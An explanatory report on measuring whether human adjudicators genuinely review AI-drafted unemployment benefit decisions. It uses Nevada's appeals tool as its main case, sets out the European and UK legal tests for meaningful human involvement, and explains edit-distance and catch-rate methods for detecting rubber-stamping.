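# Measuring whether adjudicators substantively revise AI-generated draft decisions

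## How an AI-drafted benefit decision is made and signed

A benefit determination is a public agency's decision on whether a person qualifies for a payment, such as unemployment insurance, and for how much. Staff usually make it from the file. Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR, 2026) tells claimants that its staff review statements, documents and other information from everyone involved. A worker who loses can appeal, and so can an employer who disputes an award. The appeal goes to an official who holds a hearing with both sides and issues a written decision. Nevada calls this official an appeals referee, while other systems have administrative judges or tribunal members. "Adjudicator" is the general word for all of them.

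Until recently, a person wrote that whole decision. A large language model, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now produce a first version from the hearing transcript and the case file, and Nevada has paid for a tool that does this. The draft is the text as the software first produces it, and the final decision is the text that the adjudicator signs and the parties receive. Officials who defend such tools rely heavily on the human review between the two. Measuring whether that review is real starts with identifying what a decision consists of.

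### The parts of a written decision

Take an invented case. A warehouse fires a packer after three late arrivals in one month. Her employer calls this misconduct, the agency denies her unemployment benefits, and she appeals. At the hearing she produces a text message in which her supervisor agrees to a later start. Layouts differ from agency to agency, but the decision on her appeal would have roughly these parts:

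| Part | What it holds | In the packer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | What the claimant gets | Benefits allowed, denied or modified |
| Findings of fact | What the adjudicator accepts as having happened | She came late three times; her supervisor had, or had not, agreed to it |
| Legal rule | The statute or regulation that governs the case | Misconduct at work disqualifies a worker from benefits |
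| Reasons | The steps from the facts and the rule to the outcome | Lateness that a supervisor approved is not misconduct |
| Standard text | Passages that hardly vary between decisions | Case heading, appeal rights, deadlines |

The parts depend on each other. If the adjudicator finds that the supervisor agreed to the later start, the reasons change and the outcome probably flips, though the legal rule stays put. They also take up very different amounts of room. Standard text can fill half a page in every decision, while the finding about the text message is a single sentence. (Mistakes in standard text can still hurt. A wrong deadline for the next appeal could cost the packer her case.)

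Findings of fact matter especially in Nevada because a district court cannot replace the referee's judgment on them with its own, as Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, explained in Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* (September 2024). If a referee signs a decision that rests on a fact the model made up, the court may be unable to overturn it.

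### One appeal through Nevada's tool

DETR started working with Google in September 2023, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (May 2025). The pandemic had left the agency with a backlog of more than 40,000 appeals. The state signed a $1 million contract in August 2024 (Fortune, 2024). By March 2026 the total price was $2.6 million, and DETR had spent about $1.1 million of it, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

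Under the old method, the packer's referee would hold the hearing, go back through the record, look up the law and write the decision from scratch, all within 30 days. Carl Stanfield, DETR's chief information officer, told Route Fifty that the writing could take 15 minutes for a very simple case and up to a day for one with several witnesses and exhibits.

With the tool, the hearing takes place over Zoom and software transcribes it. The transcript and the documents in evidence then go to a Google model through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for adapting models to particular jobs. Nevada chose to use retrieval-augmented generation instead of training a new model. The system searches a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals for relevant passages, then gives them to the model along with the case material. The model writes a draft that includes an analysis and a recommendation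 to approve, deny or modify the claim. Stanfield said this stage takes about two minutes.

The draft goes to the referee, who verifies its findings and the law it cites. A referee who agrees signs the decision and issues it. A referee who disagrees revises the document, and DETR then investigates the discrepancy. That, at least, is how DETR's director, Christopher Sewell, described the plan to Gizmodo. (The Nevada Independent reported that two state workers would take part in the process, but it described only the referee's job.)

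DETR's own tests suggest two ways the packer's draft decision could go wrong. When the agency ran the tool on old appeals, the drafts sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law, and the tool was not gathering information from all the appeal documents. Sewell told The Nevada Independent that his agency had fixed both faults. The first fault affects the legal rule and the second affects the findings of fact, which is harder for a reviewer to catch. Suppose the draft leaves out the text message. It cites the correct statute, lists three late arrivals with the right dates and concludes that the packer committed misconduct. Everything before the conclusion is true, so the referee can catch the mistake only by remembering the message or going back to the exhibits.

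Stanfield answers that the referees took part in the hearing and so know what to look for. This gives them an advantage over a reviewer who sees only the paper record. But he also told Route Fifty that a hearing can last five hours and that referees working without the tool had to go back through long transcripts before they wrote anything, which suggests that having attended the hearing was not enough. He also expects referees to research the law less intensively, since the tool can bring up provisions they may never have seen. Referees can check fairly quickly that a provision exists and fits the case, but to notice that a better one is missing, they would have to do the research that the tool is meant to spare them.

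Matthew Dahl, a Yale doctoral student who has studied the accuracy of legal research tools, warned in Gizmodo that once a human has edited a model's text, officials or a court could struggle to tell where a mistake came from.

### What Nevada has promised and what it has published

Sewell told Gizmodo in 2024 that a human would review every AI-written decision before it went out, and he repeated the commitment to The Nevada Independent in 2026. Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service*, a 2025 award entry, says that referees keep complete authority over the decision.

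These are promises that a person will look at the draft and sign it, but none specifies what the person must do to review it, such as rereading the exhibits or looking up the statute. Stanfield told Gizmodo that a governance committee would meet weekly during fine-tuning and quarterly after launch to monitor the system for bias and hallucinations (fluent statements with no basis in fact). The committee's role, as described, does not include monitoring the referees.

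Critics have questioned how carefully referees will review the drafts. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services argued in Gizmodo that the tool saves time only if the review is very cursory. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, read the contract and security documents for The Nevada Independent and judged the platform secure, but he worried that reviewers would trust the drafts too much. In *Wrong answers, faster*, a spring 2026 opinion column in The Nevada Independent, human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll argued that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts becomes the bottleneck, and knows it, because the director publicly champions the tool and the process exists to save time.

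Shah's version is too strong, because time saved does not prove that anyone skimmed. A referee could save hours of writing and still check the draft properly (DETR's estimates of review time range from three to thirty minutes). Driscoll's version is harder to rebut, but it is an argument about incentives. Neither had data on what referees do with drafts.

It is unclear whether the tool is in use. Route Fifty described it in the present tense in May 2025, and Stanfield said then that hours of work now took five minutes. In an award entry from the same year, DETR claimed early results, including a cut in response time of up to 75%. But the Nevada Independent article, which Arab Times carried as Associated Press copy on 10 March 2026 (*Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical*, 2026), reported that DETR was still testing the tool on old appeals and planned to start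 using it "in the coming weeks". Disappointing accuracy had prolonged the rollout; the contract requires a 90 percent success rate.

The later account deserves more trust because it draws on an interview with the agency's director and gives a reason for the delay that is unflattering to the agency. The 2025 figures therefore probably describe tests or hoped-for results. The dates also cast doubt on one of the claimed results. Route Fifty credited the tool with helping DETR catch up on its backlog, but Sewell had told Gizmodo in September 2024, months before any planned launch, that the backlog was already below 5,000. The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries* put it at more than 10,000 earlier that year, so the counts are rough. On either count, most of the 40,000 appeals had been cleared before the tool could have helped.

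According to Driscoll's column, DETR has rolled out the tool, but the column gives no launch date or number of cases. So the tool may well have been live since spring 2026. Searches turned up no later news report confirming this, and no figures on how often referees revise the drafts, in testing or in live cases. The results in the award entry concern turnaround, timeliness, consistency and data pooling. If DETR investigates every discrepancy, as Sewell said it would, its files should contain at least a rough count of the times a referee disagreed.

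Nevada does not require claimants' consent before an appeal goes through the tool, and nothing in DETR's public descriptions suggests that claimants see the draft. From the final decision alone, they cannot tell whether the referee changed every paragraph of the draft or none.

### Where other tribunals draw the line

Immigration judges in the United Kingdom use AI for smaller pieces of the work. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2025) announced in its April guidance that Copilot Chat, a private version of Microsoft's chatbot, was available on judges' devices. According to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*, training encourages immigration judges to use Copilot to produce case outlines, an index of the evidence, summaries and timelines. Copilot can also list the issues in dispute and put them into a decision template. Judges may not use it for analysis,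 but they may use it to compare a decision with summaries of the evidence and submissions and to identify anything missing from the decision.

Sources disagree about whether this counts as drafting. Eastern Eye's article presents it as drafting, but HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), which administers the courts, replied that the tool focuses on transcribing decisions that judges dictate. HMCTS's April 2026 summary is consistent with that reply, listing transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation as the uses it is exploring (HMCTS, 2026). *UK government trials AI tools in courts to cut backlog* (Bicer, 2026) also fits, as it reported in June on the trial of a transcription system in the immigration and asylum tribunals. The decision template fits less well, because a list of disputed issues largely determines which findings the judge will make. An issue missing from the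 list could therefore be missing from the decision, even if the judge wrote every reason in it.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (October 2026) sets the general rule for judges. AI tools must not determine the outcome of a case or displace judicial reasoning, and the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, as quoted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). This is the same kind of promise as Nevada's, in firmer wording.

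In 2023 Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment. He defended this on the ground that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one, which is closer to a usable test. But a Nevada referee gets the draft before writing anything, and it may cite law that is new to the referee, so even a diligent referee may not meet Birss's condition.

Unlike Nevada, Canada's Social Security Tribunal does not give its members AI drafts to approve. Its work is similar to Nevada's, since it hears appeals over employment insurance and federal pensions. Under the tribunal's policy *The Social Security Tribunal’s use of AI* (2026), in effect since 9 July 2026, members do not use AI to analyze evidence, explore facts or issues, decide a case or write a decision. The tribunal does use AI to proofread decisions that members have already written, and to make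 informal hearing transcripts that members can review alongside the recording.

In Nevada, the AI drafts a whole ruling, and the referee may do anything from rewriting it to simply signing it. Suppose two referees each sign fifty drafts without changing a word. One checks the exhibits every time and finds nothing to correct, while the other reads only the first paragraph and the outcome. The claimants' letters and the referees' signatures would be the same in both cases, so the agency would need other evidence to tell which referee checked the drafts.

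## What counts as substantive revision, and what counts as rubber-stamping

Revising a draft means changing its text, while reviewing it means checking it against the evidence and the law. A referee who checks fifty drafts against the exhibits and finds nothing to correct has reviewed the drafts without revising them. An adjudicator can also revise a draft without reviewing it, by changing the text without checking it.

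*Definitions and Distinctions* includes a definition by the writing scholar Jill Fitzgerald that splits revision into steps. A writer notices a discrepancy between the text she intended and the text on the page, decides what to change and how, and then makes the change. For an adjudicator, the intended text is the decision that the evidence and the law support. Only the last step leaves a mark in the document, so an adjudicator who searches hard for discrepancies and finds none has done the most laborious part of the job without leaving any trace of it there.

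### Surface edits and changes of meaning

Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte's 1981 taxonomy of revisions separates surface changes, which neither add nor remove information, from changes that alter a text's meaning. In the packer's decision, replacing "terminated" with "fired" is a surface change, while deleting the sentence about her supervisor's text message alters the meaning.

The taxonomy needs some adapting before it fits decisions. Researchers who built on it noticed that its two-way split groups different kinds of revision together. For example, new evidence for a claim and new reasoning about it both count as changes of meaning. The parts of a written decision supply a finer division. A substantive revision changes the outcome, a finding of fact, the legal rule applied or the reasons given. A surface edit changes wording, format or order and leaves all of these as they were. Anyone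 classifying revisions should also record which part changed, because a reversed outcome and a corrected hiring date are both substantive revisions but do not matter equally to the person whose case is being decided.

Some added information also has no bearing on the case. If the referee inserts a line saying that the hearing lasted forty minutes, the outcome, findings, rule and reasons don't change, so the line counts as a surface edit here. So does a corrected appeal deadline in the standard text. A wrong deadline can do real harm, and an agency would do well to count such corrections separately, but a corrected template is weak evidence that anybody checked the case.

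A substantive revision can also make a decision worse. The term describes what changed and leaves open whether the change was right.

Rubber-stamping is signing a draft without examining it closely enough to have corrected it if it were wrong. This definition does not depend on edits, so an adjudicator can substantively revise one part of a draft and still rubber-stamp the rest, or sign a draft unchanged after careful review without rubber-stamping it.

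### Six cases

Suppose that the tool has drafted the packer's decision and proposes to deny her benefits. The referee might do any of the following:

| What the referee does | Substantive revision? | Rubber-stamping? |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the text message and deletes "not" from "is not eligible for benefits" | Yes, the outcome | No |
| Rewrites every sentence in plainer English | No | Possibly |
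| Checks the draft against the exhibits and rightly changes nothing | No | No |
| Corrects three late arrivals to two, and still denies benefits | Yes, a finding of fact | Not on that point |
| Changes the denial to an award without opening the file | Yes, the outcome | No, but there was no review either |
| Gives the tool a new prompt and signs the new version | Yes, if the outcome, findings, rule or reasons differ from the first version | Depends on how she examines the new version |

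A referee can substantively revise a decision by deleting a single word, but the result is a bad decision unless the referee also rewrites the reasons. Otherwise, the packer's letter will award her benefits and then give reasons for denying them.

The plain-English rewrite is harder to judge. This referee certainly paid attention to the draft, because she had to read every sentence to rephrase it. But if the tool left the text message out of the passage on lateness, she could rewrite that passage well without discovering the omission.

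Correcting the number of late arrivals doesn't change the packer's payment, so a measure that looks only at outcomes would miss it. The correction still matters because a Nevada court can do little about a referee's findings. But it doesn't show that the referee reviewed the whole draft carefully. She may have only compared the draft with the clocking-in record, in which case she checked one finding properly and would have missed a mistake in another.

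If the referee who never opened the file distrusts employers and turns every denial into an award, he will correct every wrongful denial the model writes and wrongly reverse every rightful one. The definition of rubber-stamping refers to an *examination* that leads to correction because a habit that happens to produce corrections does not count as review. "Rubber-stamping" is still the wrong name for what he does, because he approved nothing.

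When a referee revises a draft by prompting the tool again, the measured revision depends on which version the final decision is compared with. If a referee notices that the draft ignores the text message, instructs the tool to consider it, and signs the second version unchanged, she has substantively revised the original draft, but a comparison with the second version would show no changes. Comparing the decision with the first version can also mislead, because a language model that writes the same decision twice may alter a finding that nobody asked it to change. A referee could also keep prompting until the tool produced the outcome he wanted. An investigator would need the prompts and every version of the text to distinguish these cases.

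### Why few edits do not prove rubber-stamping

If an agency disclosed that its referees substantively revise two drafts in a hundred, many people would take this as proof that the referees sign whatever the tool produces. Written out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. The referee substantively revised very few drafts.
2. A referee who examines drafts corrects the wrong ones.
3. More drafts were wrong than the referee revised.
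4. Therefore the referee signed wrong drafts without examining them.

Good records can show how many drafts the referee revised. It is roughly true that examining a draft leads to correcting it, but careful people also miss things, especially omissions. So even if every premise holds, the argument supports only a slightly weaker conclusion, that the referee examined the drafts badly or not at all.

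The bigger problem with this argument is its claim, usually unstated, that more drafts were wrong than the referee revised. The referee's own record cannot support that claim. Supporting it requires the draft error rate, which is the share of drafts whose proposed outcome someone other than the signing adjudicator judges to be wrong.

If a referee signs fifty drafts without changing a word, how strongly that suggests rubber-stamping depends on how often the drafts are wrong. If 2% are wrong and errors are independent, the chance that all fifty are correct is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so a perfect referee would quite often have nothing to correct. If 10% are wrong, the chance falls to 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, and the untouched batch is very strong evidence that the referee signed at least one wrong draft.

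The 90 percent success rate in Nevada's contract may refer to correct outcomes, though this is a guess. If it does, fifty unchanged drafts would look very suspicious with a tool that barely met that rate, but not with one that did much better.

A high edit count doesn't prove real review either. A referee who rewrites every draft in plainer English would have a high edit count, even without checking whether the decisions were right.

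### Would this person have caught a mistake?

Effort is useful evidence of review, but it is a poor way to define rubber-stamping, even though it is simpler than a definition based on what a person would have done. For example, a definition could count a referee as rubber-stamping if she spends under ten minutes on a draft or leaves the exhibits closed. That could miss a referee who answers email with the exhibits open on her screen, and it would wrongly count an experienced referee who remembers the hearing and might need only five minutes to check a simple lateness case.

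Correct decisions don't show that a review was substantive, because they may only reflect the model's accuracy. If they were the test, an adjudicator who never read anything would pass as long as the model was accurate and start to fail when it got worse, even though her conduct hadn't changed.

The counterfactual definition avoids both problems. Agencies promise human review as protection against wrong drafts, so what matters is what a referee would do with a wrong draft. Similarly, a smoke alarm that has been silent all year may work or may have a dead battery.

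"Wrong" has to be defined more specifically, though. A referee may be good at spotting an irrelevant statute and bad at noticing that an exhibit is missing, so the question has a separate answer for each kind of mistake. Each answer is also a matter of degree. Nobody catches every mistake, so somebody has to decide what share is enough. One reasonable benchmark would be how often the same adjudicators err when they write decisions from scratch.

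The obvious objection is that when a draft was right, nobody can observe what the referee would have done if it had been wrong.

The objection is correct for a single decision, because when an adjudicator signs a correct draft unchanged, the final decision doesn't show what she would have done with a bad one. But an agency can estimate her catch rate, the share of wrong drafts that she corrects, by looking at many decisions. Medical researchers do something similar when they compare groups of patients, since they can't observe how a treated patient would have fared without the drug. To estimate the catch rate, the agency can have independent reviewers decide a sample of cases afresh, identify the wrong drafts, and look up what the adjudicator did with them. It can also use planted errors, which are known mistakes that it puts into drafts.

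Catch rates cannot settle an individual complaint. Even if the packer learned that her referee catches 60% of wrong drafts, she could not prove that he skimmed the draft in her case. This is a weakness of the definition, because legal protections mostly apply to individual decisions.

### What the law requires of the human

European data protection law requires a similar distinction. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision on benefits has such effects, so an agency whose adjudicators merely sign AI-generated drafts could come under Article 22. The article does not bind Nevada, but European courts and regulators have had to explain what counts as human involvement under it.

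The Article 29 Working Party, the EU's advisory body on data protection, addressed this in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which the law firm Hunton summarised in *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*. Under the guidelines, oversight has to be meaningful rather than a token gesture, and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person concerned has added. For the packer, that would include the text message, even if the draft doesn't mention it.

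In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling, the EU Court of Justice relied partly on how often lenders followed a credit score. A lender had turned OQ down after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA described its scoring only in broad terms and said its clients made the actual decisions. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it, citing the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". It reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation for someone else's decision would create a risk of circumventing Article 22.

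An AI draft also prepares a decision that someone else makes, so the ruling might well apply to drafting tools. A Verfassungsblog (2023) comment on the case noted that the Court relied on the German court's description of what banks do with scores. A lawyer could presumably present similar evidence about how often adjudicators follow drafts.

The analogy is imperfect, however. The Court used the frequency to show that the score significantly affected the loan applicant. It treated the "solely automated" condition as met because SCHUFA produced the score automatically, and it did not examine how carefully bank staff reviewed anything. A referee can also check a draft against the exhibits, while SCHUFA kept the details of its calculation secret. The Court did not say what percentage "almost all" means. A percentage alone would not separate rubber-stamping from careful review anyway, since adjudicators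 who carefully check accurate drafts will also agree with almost all of them.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits. According to National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making*, the responsible person must be able to understand and critically assess the output and, where appropriate, disregard, override or reverse it. The duties for such systems apply from 2 December 2027. As summarised there, they concern what the person is able to do, so a referee with the power to override a draft and the training to know when could meet that description and still sign the draft without reviewing it.

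The European Data Protection Board reported in October 2026 that the Dutch data protection authority had fined Uber almost €825 million under Article 22 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts. No human had assessed the deactivations, so the fine does not clarify how good a review must be. Uber has appealed.

The United Kingdom has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the national data protection regulator, explained the phrase in March 2026 in draft guidance, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making). The human should:

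- assess and review the decision at a point where this has an "actual impact on the outcome";
- have the ability to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The ICO wants people to apply these criteria every time they make a decision about someone. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unchecked. A later appeal does not make up for a missing check either, because another chapter of the ICO's guidance, *What are the ADM safeguards?*, distinguishes human involvement, which happens while the decision is being made, from human intervention, which a person can request afterwards.

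The careful referee who rightly changes nothing would not meet a literal requirement of "actual impact on the outcome", since the outcome would have been the same without her. The ICO probably means that the review must come early enough and carry enough authority to change a bad decision. That reading is close to the counterfactual definition.

The criterion about data is looser than the European one. It covers the data and factors "on which the decision was based", and a text message that the tool overlooked is arguably not among them. The ICO's example resembles the packer's case. An employer's clocking-in system flags a worker as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. But a manager who reviewed only the clocking-in data would confirm that the worker was late without learning that a supervisor had agreed to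 it.

This guidance is not final. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the consultation closed on 29 May 2026 and the ICO had indicated a final version for the summer. None seems to have appeared. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, should follow in 2027 at the earliest.

None of these European or British tests sets a minimum rate of revision, a catch rate or any other measure that an agency could test itself against. Most of their requirements are preconditions for catching mistakes. An adjudicator needs authority, training and the evidence to correct a wrong draft, but one who has all three may still not read the draft. The ICO tells organisations to keep a record of how the human was involved but doesn't specify what the record should contain.

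Without a measure of substantive revision, the available figures are self-reported. The ICO's impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. Organisations have a legal reason to overstate their checking, because a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside the rules on automated decisions. The ICO also notes that many organisations label their systems "decision support".

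The nearest thing to a measure comes from a 2019 ICO blog post, summarised in Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019). The ICO wanted regular monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system *and* cannot demonstrate that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. Their decisions might then count as solely automated. The ICO gave no threshold for "routinely", but it treated agreement as a reason to look closer and let reviewers respond with evidence of their assessment. Both referees with fifty untouched drafts would have to explain themselves, and the one who had checked the exhibits would need to have kept some record of doing so.

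## Edit distance between the draft and the final text

An agency that keeps both the draft and the final decision can compare them by computer in seconds. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. It is also called Levenshtein distance, after Vladimir Levenshtein, a Soviet mathematician who described it in 1965.

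### Counting the changes

Suppose the draft in the packer's appeal contains the sentence "The supervisor had not agreed, so this decision denies benefits." The referee changes it to "The supervisor had agreed, so this decision allows benefits."

Removing "not" takes four character deletions, three for the letters and one for a space. Turning "denies" into "allows" takes five substitutions, because only the final "s" stays the same, so the character-level edit distance is nine. The word-level distance is two, because the referee deletes "not" and substitutes "allows" for "denies".

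In a longer text, many sequences of edits can turn one version into the other, and a program has to find the shortest. It first solves smaller versions of the problem. For "had not agreed" and "had agreed", comparing word by word, it fills in the grid below. Each cell holds the distance between the draft's words down to that row and the final decision's words up to that column.

| | (nothing) | had | agreed |
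|---|---|---|---|
| **(nothing)** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **had** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **not** | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **agreed** | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The top row and the left column are simple counts, since turning nothing into "had agreed" takes two insertions. Every other cell follows one rule. If D(i, j) is the distance between the first i words of the draft and the first j words of the final decision, then

D(i, j) = min[ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c ]

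where c is 0 if the two words match and 1 if they differ. The three terms stand for a deletion, an insertion and a substitution (or a match, which costs nothing). The bottom right cell holds the answer, which is 1.

Words are a better unit than characters for measuring edits to decisions. Replacing "terminated" with "fired" takes seven character edits, while deleting "not" and the space beside it takes four, so a character count gives more weight to a surface edit than to a reversed finding simply because the words are longer. A word count scores each change as one edit, which still treats them as equally important.

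To find out where the changes are, and not just how many there are, an agency needs a diff, the comparison programmers use to see how a file has changed. Eugene Myers published the best-known diff algorithm in 1986, and the version-control program Git uses it by default. It finds a shortest list of insertions and deletions that turns one text into the other. A program can get a similar list by tracing a path back through the Levenshtein grid, but Myers's method is much faster when the texts are nearly the same. It has no substitutions, so replacing "denies" with "allows" counts as two edits, and the packer's sentence has three edits instead of two. An agency that switches from one method to the other will therefore see its edit counts jump even if its referees revise drafts exactly as before.

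Neither method has an operation for moving text. If a referee moves a 120-word paragraph from the end of the findings to the beginning, the program counts about 120 deletions and 120 insertions. In a 900-word draft, that is an edit rate of 27%, even though no finding has changed. Some comparison tools detect moved blocks and report them separately. An agency should use one of these tools, because reordering is a surface edit.

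### What to divide by

An edit count has to be compared with a length, and the choice of length can change the result a great deal. If one referee cuts 600 words from a 900-word draft and another keeps the whole draft and adds 600 words, both have changed 600 words, or 67% of the draft's length. As a share of the final text's length, the same edits come to 200% for the first referee and 40% for the second.

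| Edits divided by | 600 words deleted | 600 words added |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the draft | 67% | 67% |
| Length of the final decision | 200% | 40% |
| Length of the longer text | 67% | 40% |

Dividing by the length of the final decision gives 200% for the cut because only 300 words remain. The same amount of editing looks five times as heavy when it consists of deletions rather than additions. Dividing by the longer text keeps the rate at or below 100%, but the adjudicator can change the denominator by adding text. The length of the draft is the best default because it is fixed before the adjudicator starts editing. The rate can still exceed 100% if the adjudicator adds more than 900 words, which is awkward but easy to explain.

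The edit rate for a set of drafts depends on how it is averaged. Suppose a referee changes 150 words of a 300-word draft and none of a 2,700-word draft. The average of the two rates is 25%, while total edits divided by total words gives 5%. Both are correct, so a published edit rate should come with its formula.

Standard text lowers the edit rate because adjudicators rarely have a reason to change it. If 400 words of a 900-word draft are headings, deadlines and appeal rights, an adjudicator who changes 50 of the remaining words has an edit rate of 5.6% for the whole document and 10% for the part that concerns the case. If the agency added another 400 words about appeal rights to every draft, the whole-document rate would fall to 3.8%. An agency can avoid this by leaving out the standard text and scoring the outcome, findings, rule and reasons separately, if its drafts have headings a program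 can recognise.

### Two words against three hundred

Suppose two referees receive the same 900-word draft, which denies the packer benefits. Anna opens the exhibits, finds the text message and makes the two changes in the example above. Ben dislikes the draft's style and replaces 300 words with plainer ones that mean the same.

| Part of the draft | Words | Changed by Anna | Changed by Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
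| Outcome | 20 | 1 (5%) | 0 |
| Findings of fact | 250 | 1 (0.4%) | 120 (48%) |
| Legal rule | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasons | 150 | 0 | 80 (53%) |
| Standard text | 400 | 0 | 100 (25%) |
| Whole draft | 900 | 2 (0.2%) | 300 (33%) |

Anna reverses the outcome with an edit rate of 0.2%. Ben changes nothing in law with a rate of 33%. (Rewriting the reasons to match, as she should, would raise her rate.)

Scoring each part of the decision separately makes Anna's work easier to find, because hardly anyone changes a word in a 20-word outcome for style. It doesn't correct for Ben's edits to the findings, where his rate is more than a hundred times hers. An agency that ranked referees by edit rate would therefore commend Ben and raise concerns with Anna.

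An edit distance of zero shows that the adjudicator signed the tool's draft unchanged, and so made no substantive revision. For any other score, someone has to read the edits to tell whether they were substantive.

### Edit counts in software and scientific writing

Researchers in other fields have measured how much people edit AI drafts, and their results also show a gap between how much people edit and how much the edits matter. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a study at Google in which a language model drafted marking guides for 50 software bugs. Each guide listed what a correct repair had to do. One engineer edited the draft and justified the edits in writing, then another engineer checked both. The character-level edit distance divided by the length of the draft had a median of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.7.

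The engineers changed 44 of the 50 draft guides. According to their justifications, they removed unnecessary demands from 31 and corrected the model's factual errors and hallucinations in only nine. The edit rate alone doesn't distinguish between these kinds of change, so it can't show how often the engineers corrected errors.

The edits also mattered more than you would expect from a median of 14%. The model used the guides to judge 115 repairs, and the researchers compared its verdicts with a human consensus using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.38 with the unedited guides and 0.57 with the edited ones. Most of the gain came from valid repairs that the original guides had wrongly excluded. However, the researchers edited the guides themselves and wanted them to be as good as possible, so their 88% modification rate can't be used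 to predict how often a referee with a backlog would change a draft.

Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, ran a randomised trial with 297 people from computer science. Each participant edited three research abstracts, either human-written originals or versions by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and could earn a $15 bonus if reviewers accepted the result. When participants did not know the source, they changed about 63 fewer characters in the AI abstracts than in the human ones. They also rated the AI abstracts as more readable, and readable texts got fewer edits. Reviewers accepted the two kinds at similar rates.

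Telling participants that a text came from an AI did not make them edit it more. The average edit distance fell from 245 characters to 211, although the difference could be due to chance. This is relevant to adjudicators because they know where their drafts come from.

If the pattern carries over, adjudicators will edit a fluent draft lightly whether or not it is correct. The trial did not test this, because it did not compare accurate abstracts with inaccurate ones. Its more useful result is that editors varied widely. The standard deviation for AI abstracts of unknown source was about 307 characters, larger than the average. When Hazra and colleagues separated the influence of the abstract from that of the editor, they attributed almost none of the variation to the abstract. Most of it seemed to come from the editors' own styles. Participants with doctorates also departed from the average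 pattern and edited the AI texts more heavily.

An agency that applied one edit-rate threshold to all its referees would therefore mostly measure how much each referee likes to rewrite. It would do better to compare each referee's edit rate with their own past rates. A drop in Ben's rate from 33% to zero in a month would be worth asking him about, even though Anna's steady 0.2% may be normal for her.

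### Measuring changes of meaning

One proposed fix is to compare meanings instead of words. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Ideally, the score would stay near 1 after Ben's restyling and fall after Anna's correction.

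Yu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, applied this kind of score to human-written peer reviews from a machine-learning conference. They had a language model edit the reviews at four levels, from minimum to maximum, and similarity to the original fell as the editing increased. The score therefore tracks the amount of rewriting, but edit distance already measures that. They studied a model revising human text and left people revising AI drafts to future work.

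Embeddings are poor at capturing negation, which is what matters in the packer's case. "The claimant is eligible" and "the claimant is not eligible" share a topic and almost all their words, and embedding models often give them very similar vectors. If the model turns the entire decision into one vector, a single "not" among 900 words will barely change that vector. Ben's version could easily score as less similar to the draft than Anna's. Comparing sentence by sentence would help a little, and a model trained to detect contradictions would probably help more.

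Small but important details can disappear in the same way. Yu and colleagues read 32 reviews by people and GPT-4o and found that the human reviewers usually cited particular sections, tables or results, while GPT-4o's reviews were general. Earlier research had found GPT-4's reviews about as similar to human reviews as human reviews are to each other, and Yu's team thought that shared high-level comments could explain this. Two decisions could also be similar overall even if only one mentioned the packer's text message.

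People can classify the edits instead, as researchers have done with clinicians' changes to AI-written notes. A coder gets the draft and the final decision side by side, with the changes marked, and records whether the outcome, a finding, the rule or the reasons changed. Two coders should do this independently so that the agency can see how often they agree, and neither should know which adjudicator made the decision.

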